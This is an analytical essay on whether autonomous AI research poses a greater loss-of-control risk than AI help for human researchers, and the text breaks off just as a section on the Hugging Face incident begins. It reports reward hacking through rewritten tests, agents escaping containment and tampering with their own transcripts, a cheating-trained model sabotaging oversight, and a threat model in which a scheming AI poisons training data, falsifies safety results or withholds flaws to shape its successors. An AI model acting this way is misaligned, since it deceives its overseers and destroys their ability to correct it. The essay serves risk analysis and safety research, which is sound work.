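# Why autonomous AI research may matter more for loss of control than AI help for human researchers

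## AI help and AI autonomy in AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including making them safe. People used to do nearly all of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier.

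AI can contribute to AI research in two ways. One is uplift, where AI makes human researchers faster or better while they still direct the work and judge its results. The other is autonomous AI research, where AI systems choose, run and judge the work themselves, with little or no human involvement. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI think autonomous research leads more easily to systems that nobody can control. Others reply that human teams with enough AI help could also end up building such systems.

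### One research project, done two ways

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. After that, someone has to decide whether a finding goes into the next model.

Take an imaginary but ordinary project. A company wants its next model to be better at long programming jobs, and someone suspects that a change in post-training would help. (Post-training is the stage in which developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and shape its behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct answers.)

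Under uplift, a researcher picks the question, perhaps after asking a model for twenty candidates and rejecting most of them. AI writes much of the code for the experiment, and she reads it, or at least the parts she distrusts. AI starts and monitors the training runs, alerts her when one goes wrong, and draws the graphs. She decides whether the improvement is real or an accident of the test. Then she and her colleagues debate whether to use the new recipe on a full-sized model, and one of them signs off.

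In autonomous AI research, an AI system examines the current model's failures, identifies long programming tasks as a weakness and assigns computing time to the problem. It writes the code, and other copies of the system review it. It runs a hundred variants, drops the bad ones, interprets the remaining results and adds the winning change to the recipe for the next model. People may have set the general goal months before and may get a summary afterwards, but the change can go in without anyone understanding it.

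Today's systems are much closer to autonomy at some steps of research than at others, and coding is furthest along. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They are more cautious about large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems arise, and where there is little data on how well AI performs. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that covered most of the research process. It generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people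 can finish in hours or days.

### A scale from help to autonomy

Most real work falls somewhere between the two versions of the project. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a way to specify where. Its model is O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is far too coarse to track automation, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company and rated each from 0 to 5. The table applies the six levels to one task in the imaginary project, writing the experiment's code.

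| Level | Epoch AI's label | How the code gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | The researcher writes all of it. |
| 1 | Marginal | She looks up the odd command with a chatbot and works as she always did. |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the job; she drives it and reviews everything. |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI writes large pieces under her close direction; she makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. |
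| 4 | Leads | She makes a general request and AI does most of the job; she supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole job with little or no involvement from her. |

The ratings apply to individual tasks, so a single project can be rated level 4 for its code and level 2 for the decision about what goes into the next model. Epoch AI tried to make a detailed list of tasks like that decision, because people disagree about how soon AI will have the research "taste" such tasks require.

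Levels 1 to 3 are clearly uplift and level 5 is clearly autonomy, but level 4 is harder to classify. A person still approves the output, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition of "leads" doesn't require her to understand it. If she does understand it, she is still judging the work, and this is a strong form of uplift. But level 4 also covers a person who approves whatever passes the tests, whose part is closer to a formality.

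Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the scale to measure its own AI R&D work and published the results in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. By subtraction, more than 64% of the work was at "collaborates", the level at which a person directs closely and makes the decisions.

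Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic drew its ratings from internal work records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The published accounts also disagree on the starting point, since Chan, Winter and colleagues date the rise from 1% in March. A rise from about 1% to about 25% within half a year is hard to explain by the rating method alone, but the exact figure of 26% is too uncertain to rely on.

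Outsiders have little evidence for checking how autonomously AI does research inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes public knowledge of AI R&D automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The evaluation organisation METR had privileged access when it examined a related quantity, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

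Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the 26% as work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". But "autonomous" is the name of the next level up on Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic says it has not reached that level anywhere. A reader who saw only the first description could easily conclude that a quarter of Anthropic's research already runs without people.

### What would count as full automation

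The top of the scale causes more confusion than the middle. People use "full automation of AI R&D" to describe quite different conditions, so forecasts that seem to conflict may be about different events.

The tasks involved in AI research will change, which complicates the simplest definition of full automation, that every task on a list reaches level 5. Epoch AI notes that AI systems doing research may never need to write memos for colleagues, since they may have other ways to share findings, and that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. People may also take on new tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that more AI involvement could shift human effort towards verifying that experiments were properly designed and run. A company could therefore reach level 5 on every task in a list from 2026 while hundreds of employees still worked full time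 checking results. For anyone worried about control, the work of those employees is the most important fact about the company, but it would not be included in the task count.

Company leaders tend to speak of an "automated AI researcher" instead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects one by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. The phrase could mean an AI that works under a human manager or one that works alongside thousands of copies with no manager.

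Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. According to Raj, Anthropic uses the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, and the company says this has not happened. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two statements are compatible because Amodei is describing AI's growing contribution to the next generation of AI, which is a matter of degree, while Anthropic's usage refers to the complete loop. But whether a reader concludes that the loop exists will depend on which statement they read.

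Another test is how much a company's progress would slow if all of its technical staff left and its AI systems stayed, regardless of how many tasks each had been doing. If progress would nearly stop, people are still essential, however small their share of the work. Suppose people do only 5% of the work, but that 5% is choosing which results to build on. A count of tasks would put automation at 95%, yet research could nearly stop without them. Conversely, people might still do half of the tasks out of habit, or because they like the work, at a company that would hardly slow down if they left.

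This seems to me the wrong place to stop, though, because the test has gaps of its own.

Nobody can actually run the test of removing a company's human researchers and seeing how far AI progress slows. The result would also depend on the threshold, since full automation will be dated later if progress must slow by less than a tenth than if it may slow by half. It would depend on the period measured too, because half-finished ideas could sustain progress for some weeks after the staff left. Companies look far from passing any version of the test. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that AI progress would likely slow dramatically even if companies kept a tenth of today's human researchers, or kept them all working at a tenth of their current speed.

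The staff test also doesn't measure whether people are still present. A company that could do without its researchers may keep them on, with the authority to stop any experiment. Another may hand its research over to AI too early, slowing the work and leaving nobody to watch it. The test therefore helps estimate how fast research can go, but not who would catch a mistake. Company safety frameworks, which set the levels of AI ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards, use still other wordings.

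### The terms for what could go wrong

People risk losing oversight of AI research as they withdraw from the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide oversight into understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that takes place. For example, a company may employ many people who could find the flaw in an experiment but never ask them to check for it, because it wants to save time or money.

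One flaw they might find is reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was wanted. In the imaginary project, an AI system told to raise the score on a programming test could rewrite the test so that broken programs pass. The score would rise, but the next model would be no better at programming.

Misalignment covers any case in which a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Scheming is a narrower and more worrying case, in which a system hides its misaligned aims from its developers while pursuing them. If a system hacks a reward openly and its logs record every step, a careful reader of the logs will catch it. A scheming system is much harder to catch this way, because it may shape its logs to mislead the reader.

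The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. Chan, Winter and colleagues present this as an example of AI systems bypassing containment. They fear that more capable systems could go further and keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in lasting networks that people struggle to shut down.

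They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The term describes the speed of progress, not who is in charge, so an intelligence explosion and loss of control could in principle each occur without the other. However, if new models arrived very quickly, people would have less time to notice trouble.

### Where the worry began

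The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He was optimistic about this only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

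Good's argument starts from full autonomy, with a machine that no longer needs human designers. It doesn't cover the long period when people and AI systems do the research together, which much of the current dispute is about.

By 2024, this worry had led to a proposed rule. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Uplift meets both conditions, fully autonomous research meets neither, and work at the "leads" level has at least nominal approval but little assistance.

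Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a company could honour the rule only by keeping people who understand what they sign. An analogy from Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggests otherwise. Programmers long ago stopped writing in assembly, the instructions closest to the machine, and higher-level languages let them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Perhaps researchers can likewise direct work whose details they never read. The analogy is weakest when the tool may be unreliable, because compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, seldom introduce errors and do not try to hide them.

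## The argument that autonomy is the greater danger

A human researcher contributes more than labour to AI research. She also acts as a check on it, and the case against autonomous research is about what happens when that check disappears. Set out in steps, it has five premises:

1. A person who takes part in AI research does four things that help keep AI systems under control. She catches faults, limits the pace, supplies the aims, and keeps the expertise she would need to step in.
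2. Under uplift, people go on doing all four.
3. People who can still judge the work use their judgment cautiously.
4. Autonomous research takes all four away together.
5. An AI system built without them is likelier to escape human control.

If all five hold, autonomous research is likelier than uplift to end in loss of control.

### What a person in the process does

Catching faults is the most obvious of the four. A researcher who reads the code can spot reward hacking, such as a rewritten test, and stop the change before it reaches the next model. If nobody reads it, the next model may inherit the flaw and go on to do research for its own successor.

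People also slow research down, mostly without meaning to. Experiments wait while someone sleeps, reads a result or argues about it with a colleague. In an interview for Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at a frontier AI company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that will disappear once models can evaluate their own answers.

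The delay is useful because safety checks take time. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that faster rounds of development leave less time to verify each model before it helps build the next. Slower progress also helps people outside the company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures and governments falling behind the technology. It notes that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release, so fast progress inside a company could catch the institutes unprepared.

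People disagree about how much faster research would go without humans. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, the argument has to depend more on the other three things people do.

A human researcher sets the aims by deciding which weakness to work on and what would count as an improvement. A benchmark score only approximates what the company wants, and somebody has to notice when the two diverge. An AI system that picks its own research goals could take the research in a direction no person chose, even if it hid nothing.

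Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people who become less involved could lose both the "opportunities and expertise" they need to find and fix problems. A company can restore the opportunities in a day by requiring human sign-off again, but researchers who haven't followed the work for a year will need longer to regain their understanding of it. This is why Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand how their models are trained, tested and shown to be safe, not just keep the facts on file.

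The four depend on one another, since a slower pace gives people time to look for faults, but only someone with expertise will recognise them. But the premise that autonomy removes all four together is too strong. A company could let AI systems run whole research projects and still make them wait a month before training each new model, or keep people in charge of the goals. Clymer and colleagues themselves set separate thresholds for the automation of research and for rapid improvement in dangerous abilities, and write that the two "may but need not coincide".

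AI systems could also take over some of the checking, and might do it better than people on long and tedious code, which would weaken the last premise. But Chan, Winter and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved challenge and report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. An AI reviewer that shares the flaws of the system it reviews may also miss the faults that matter.

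### Three conclusions that need different premises

Three conclusions are easy to run together here, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The most modest conclusion is that autonomy adds risk even when progress is equally fast. Two companies could finish equally capable models on the same day, one with researchers reading the results and choosing the next steps, and the other with AI systems doing everything. If the model built without people is more dangerous, speed can't be the reason. The conclusion therefore holds even if the delay people cause does nothing for safety. It requires only that people catch and act on some faults that the AI systems would have let through, which they could do without being especially careful or skilled.

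Claiming that autonomy is the larger source of risk overall is a much bigger step. It requires uplift to be fairly safe, so people must actually keep their judgment while AI helps them and exercise that judgment cautiously. The conclusion also depends on facts not covered by the five premises: how likely companies are to adopt autonomous research, how long uplift will continue first, and whether human teams could build an uncontrollable system before then.

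Autonomous research could be more dangerous than uplift wherever it occurs and still contribute less to the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that autonomous research would carry a 20% chance of loss of control, but there is only a 25% chance that anyone adopts it. It then contributes five percentage points of risk. If the years of uplift, which are already under way, carry a 6% chance, uplift is the larger source of risk.

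A defender of the argument could reply that uplift is dangerous mainly because it leads to autonomy. That may well be true, but it makes part of the dispute a matter of classification. If researchers with AI help build the system that takes over their work and then escapes, one could attribute the disaster to either uplift or autonomy.

The remaining conclusion, that autonomy is the better trigger for safeguards, is a practical one. Autonomy could be a good trigger even if it is the smaller source of risk, provided people can measure it and it appears well before the danger. But if human teams can reach dangerous abilities first, safeguards triggered by autonomy could come too late, even if autonomy is the larger source of risk. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson starts from a similar practical problem, asking how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement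 and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues set their first threshold well short of full autonomy. A company crosses it when giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. That could happen while all its staff are still working and reading every result. Their threshold for rapid improvement is crossed if AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. They add that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a threshold crossed only after people have left the process would probably come too late for many of those practices.

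### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball made a version of the argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He accepts that autonomy is dangerous but defends nearly everything short of it. Ball works at OpenAI and states that the post reflects only his own views.

Ball distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In weak recursion, the technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for more railways, and engineers use software to write better software. Ball considers this the historical norm and says AI has been an input to better AI for years. He calls it weak only by comparison, since he also counts it among the strongest forces in the history of technology.

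In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. He doesn't think even humans do it, because each generation passes on more knowledge to the next but doesn't design better brains for its children.

He calls strong recursion, in which AI controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, a bad idea however useful it might be, and he supports laws and norms worldwide to prevent it. He wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact". A physics professor in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) takes a similar position in harsher words, calling full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

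Commentators still disagree about how near strong recursion is. Ball reads METR's study of Anthropic as ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. Zvi Mowshowitz, however, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from the same study puts full self-improvement less than a year away. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people were still in control but also found "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

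Ball concedes that weak recursion could raise the abilities of frontier AI faster than ever before over the next year or so. It could also significantly raise the risks from the top systems, including in cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. He therefore supports requiring the largest companies to embed outside evaluators in their development teams, publish reports of worrying incidents, maintain rigorous cybersecurity, be open about their safety practices and undergo audits.

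Ball opposes a ban on using AI to build AI. He argues that the abilities that worry people could also produce new materials and medical treatments, and that the software weaknesses AI finds already existed. Every frontier company's safety strategy, he says, relies on AI, for instance to monitor agents, improve cybersecurity and study how models work inside. He fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any such use as a disease, as he thinks parts of the climate movement came to treat energy use. A ban would hurt his employer, which is a reason to read him carefully but doesn't make his examples wrong.

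Ball thus gives strong support to only one of the three conclusions, that autonomy adds a danger of its own. He calls that danger "relatively narrow" and does not claim that weak recursion is the smaller risk overall. He would also require safeguards before AI research becomes autonomous, since he proposes the audits and outside evaluators as a response to weak recursion.

The comparison with iron is also limited because AI is taking over more and more of the researcher's job, whereas iron never did the smith's. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that computer chips also help people design better chips, but suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it could do. In a wide range of cases between the smith's iron and a system that plans its own successor, AI does most of the planning and a person adjusts it. Ball's two definitions don't settle how to classify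 these cases.

Ball's test is to ask "who, exactly, is doing the specifying", but that only checks whether people still supply the aims. Researchers might specify every task but have no time to look for faults in the results and no real understanding of how AI produced them. By Ball's test, this would still look like weak recursion, even though most of the human check would be gone.

### What 25 AI researchers expect

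Field and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how AI researchers see the matter. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

The interviewers recruited people who had written about self-improvement, were connected with relevant workshops, or had been suggested by earlier participants or professional contacts, so researchers who already took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. The first author alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

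Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The paper adds that "many" saw it as the main driver of AI risk, a stronger view that the count of 20 does not measure. The worry that automation would amplify all the other risks appeared in 18 transcripts, and concern about adaptation lag appeared in 17.

Some other figures differ between the paper's abstract and its results. The abstract lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the results list it in only six transcripts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal. The results are the safer guide because they show whose answers were included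 and how those answers divided.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path from assistant to autonomous developer. AI first speeds up researchers who still check its work. Then it handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally it runs complete research cycles. One professor predicted that at that last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people.

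In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), his essay on the interviews, Field describes a final stage in which removing human oversight improves the results. The pessimists among his interviewees thought that companies would then have every reason to remove people entirely, and that humans would lose control over AI development as a result. The optimists thought that people could still set the goals and enjoy the benefits. The two camps in effect disagree about whether autonomy must also end people's role in choosing aims.

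They also disagreed about whether AI will get that far soon. By Field's count, 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed the question expected existing scaling trends to suffice. Others thought AI still lacked abilities such as memory, creativity or telling true hypotheses from false ones. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Sixteen transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, and two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement at all. Field understates this dissent by writing that the researchers don't disagree about whether such improvement is possible.

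The participants were split on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher explained that one difficulty is that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it was meant to mark.

None of this shows that the 20 researchers considered autonomy more dangerous than uplift. Field and colleagues defined the systems for participants as any that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, and a good coding assistant fits that description. The most common fear, that automation speeds up every other threat, would apply just as well to human teams that AI had made very fast. The interviews are good evidence that people close to the work worry about automating AI research, but they don't establish which degree of automation deserves the most worry.

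### The two premises most open to attack

Uplift may not preserve human judgment, because a person can stay in the process but stop following it. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check in time what AI agents have done. He would measure human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise its severity. A company could require a human signature on every change and still do very badly on that measure.

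Clymer and colleagues expect market pressure to push companies towards handing most software research to AI agents, so human researchers may exercise less judgment even while they are formally in charge. This would most weaken the claim that autonomy is the larger risk overall, because AI help for human researchers would then carry many of the same dangers. The claim that autonomy is riskier when research moves at the same speed could still hold, as long as the remaining people still caught some problems.

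The premise that people use their judgment cautiously can fail even when their judgment is excellent. A researcher may see that a model isn't safe enough to help build the next one, but her company may go ahead anyway because a rival is a few weeks behind. Field writes that companies are under market pressure to create AI systems capable of AI research whether or not they can do it safely. In that situation, her expertise doesn't protect anyone, and it may even help the company build the dangerous model sooner, since a good researcher wastes less time on ideas that won't work.

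## How a flawed AI researcher could pass its flaws to its successors

Most flaws in an AI model stop causing trouble once the developer replaces the model. A flaw in a system that does AI research could last longer, because the system's work goes into the next model, which may inherit the flaw and then do the next round of research. This danger would exist even if autonomous research moved no faster than human research with AI help.

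### From one model into the next

A flawed system's work can enter the next model in at least four forms: code, training data, graders and conclusions. In the imaginary project to make a model better at long programming jobs, the AI system writes the training code. Suppose a bug in that code drops the examples that teach a model to admit when it has failed. The next model will admit failure less often, even though it copied nothing from the old one.

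The system could pass on its flaws more directly through training data, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. If the system supplies ten thousand worked solutions and a few hundred of them pass their tests by cheating, the next model also learns from those few hundred.

A grader is the program or model that scores attempts during training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An AI researcher that treats rewriting a test as a fair way to pass it may build a grader that gives full marks for doing so.

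False conclusions can do damage for longer. If the system wrongly reports that a safety check makes no difference, the company may drop the check for every later model.

Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI agent could do several of these things on purpose. It could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in large volumes of synthetic training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or insert bugs that delay those experiments. If the developer used it to evaluate other models, it could also fail to report their harmful behaviour. The researchers present these as possibilities for developers to prepare for, not as behaviour they observed.

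Training data and graders are the most likely to reproduce the original flaw, because they directly shape the next model's behaviour. Bugs and false conclusions are more likely to create a new flaw or leave an old one uncorrected.

All four can pass on a flaw by accident. This only requires that the flaw affects the system's output, a developer reuses that output, and review misses the problem. The system doesn't have to know that it has a flaw or will have a successor. Doing this deliberately requires much more, because the system must have aims of its own, hide them, and find a way to give them to a different model.

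### A harmless habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of accidental inheritance, in which the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, soon after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had risen by 175%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time, but by GPT-5.4 it had grown enough for the company to search for a cause.

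The habit came mostly from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained it with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them.

During training, mentions of goblins also rose in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop in which the reward encourages the habit, the model's answers show it more often, and some of those answers become training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

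The goblin case includes most of the accidental route, although a fondness for goblins is not worrying misalignment. A faulty reward produced the trait, output carried it, and a later model trained on such output. The case also shows that noticing a flaw isn't enough to stop it, because GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. The company had to tell the finished model to avoid goblins when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

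This happened at a company where people still directed the research, so inheritance doesn't only happen in autonomous AI research. People also helped to end the habit. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to check for them, and employees noticed the habit again when they tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI also used its AI coding agent, Codex, to compare answers and find the reward that caused the habit.

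Goblins are unusually easy to find, however, because anyone can search for the word. A keyword search wouldn't find a habit of slightly overstating how well an experiment went. Someone would have to read the experiments closely and notice that the conclusions were too favourable, which people would stop doing under full autonomy.

### Traits in data that looks clean

Some traits may pass between models through data that contains no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too.

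Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another team later found it in a small Gemma model. If the effect is general, a developer could read every line of an AI system's training data and still miss what the system would learn from it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of how the trait passes from teacher to student. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a trait can correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. The researchers identified the direction that the cat-style instruction produced in the teacher. The student picked up almost nothing when they removed that direction while the teacher was generating data. When they instead added the direction without the instruction, the student acquired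 the trait at a significantly higher rate than it would have from an unaltered teacher.

That finding is partly reassuring, because a developer who knew the direction could remove it before generating the data. But the researchers had chosen the trait, so they knew what to look for. A developer unaware of a flaw in its research system would have to discover the flaw before it could remove it.

A love of cats is also much simpler than misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied how misaligned behaviour itself passes from a teacher to a student through harmless-looking data. In one set-up, the student learned only from text the teacher had written. In another, it saw the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which carries more information. In a third, the student wrote the text itself with guidance from the teacher. The study found that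 the teacher determines the direction in which the student's behaviour changes and the data determines the size of the change.

The researchers also tested whether an aligned teacher could correct a misaligned student using data unrelated to safety. To the extent that this works, successors could inherit good behaviour as well as bad, and a company whose research systems were well aligned might benefit.

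These laboratory results may not apply to the models that companies release. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to one training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves compute by training a small set of parameters added to a finished model and leaving the rest unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may pose little risk to a company that trains all of its next model's parameters. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't settle whether LoRA is the cause, because OpenAI does not disclose how its public fine-tuning service works.

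Training text that openly discusses AI can also affect a model's alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on text that included ordinary writing about AI, filtered it out, or added synthetic text about misaligned or well-aligned AI. It concluded that such discourse causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". In one of its test questions, a model chooses whether to build a successor that keeps a "continuity of purpose across AI generations". A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real control over its successor, but the paper's overall result gives developers a reason to monitor what research systems write about AI if that writing later becomes training data.

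### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is probably the flaw most likely to pass from one model to the next, because companies normally choose to build on the model with the highest score. A model that cheats without being detected scores higher than an equally able model that doesn't cheat, so companies will tend to build on the one that cheats.

This matters more if a model that cheats on programming tests also does worse things. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this by training GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated by changing the tests, skipping them or writing the expected results straight into the program. It then compared this model with a baseline model that had not learned to cheat.

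One of their evaluations let models remove a safety mechanism that stood in the way of their task, for instance by deleting safety checks to make a system run more efficiently. A version of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, that had learned reward hacking sabotaged oversight more often than the baseline version. The researchers conclude that reward hacking causes "some misaligned behaviors". This limited claim is appropriate because they had exposed the models to a high concentration of cheating and measured the effects in invented scenarios.

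Still, an autonomous research system would face decisions such as whether to delete a safety check for efficiency. If a system that had learned to cheat on tests deleted such a check while preparing the next model's training, its flaw could lead to weaker oversight of that model.

Penalising the behaviour may not remove it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in his Hinton Lectures (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer could then believe it had fixed a flaw when it had only made the flaw harder to find in the next generation.

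### What deliberate inheritance would require

A scheming system might try to shape its successor on purpose. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out how this could lead to loss of control. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, limits the map to cases where an AI system carries out the harmful actions itself. The system must meet three conditions:

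1. Its developer has deployed it for AI research.
2. It is highly capable.
3. It is misaligned and has a propensity to scheme.

Anthropic's measurements of Claude's role in its research show that companies already meet the deployment condition. The capability condition is harder to assess because it depends on what the system would have to do. Apollo Research doesn't assume that the system can carry out every action perfectly or always escape detection.

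The condition about scheming is the most uncertain. Apollo notes that a scheming system tries to conceal its intentions, so a developer could unknowingly use one for AI research. This makes the threat plausible but doesn't show that it is likely, and Apollo describes the route to loss of control as "hypothesized".

Even a system that met all three conditions might fail. It would need aims that extend to future models, since a system that only wants a high score on today's task gains nothing from influencing its successor. It would also have to know which data or rewards would produce the aims it wanted. Human researchers can't yet predict this reliably, which is why misalignment remains an open problem, and a scheming system might find it just as hard. It might find it easier to prevent a correction, because a system that reviews other models can leave an existing flaw in place by not reporting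 it.

There is no publicly known case of one production model passing scheming on to another. The closest experiments tested whether misalignment persists through memory rather than training. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), ten models that researchers had instructed to be misaligned carried the behaviour into later sessions through stored notes in 58% of runs overall. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the danger, because successful scheming would leave few signs. We can also learn little about scheming from cases of accidental inheritance, such as the goblins, which GPT-5.5 had no plan to preserve.

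### What unsupervised agents did at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of misconduct by a large group of unsupervised AI agents. It shows how agents can behave when nobody is watching them, and how training can encourage that behaviour. It can't show that flaws pass between generations, because it happened during an evaluation of cybersecurity skills and the agents were not building a successor.

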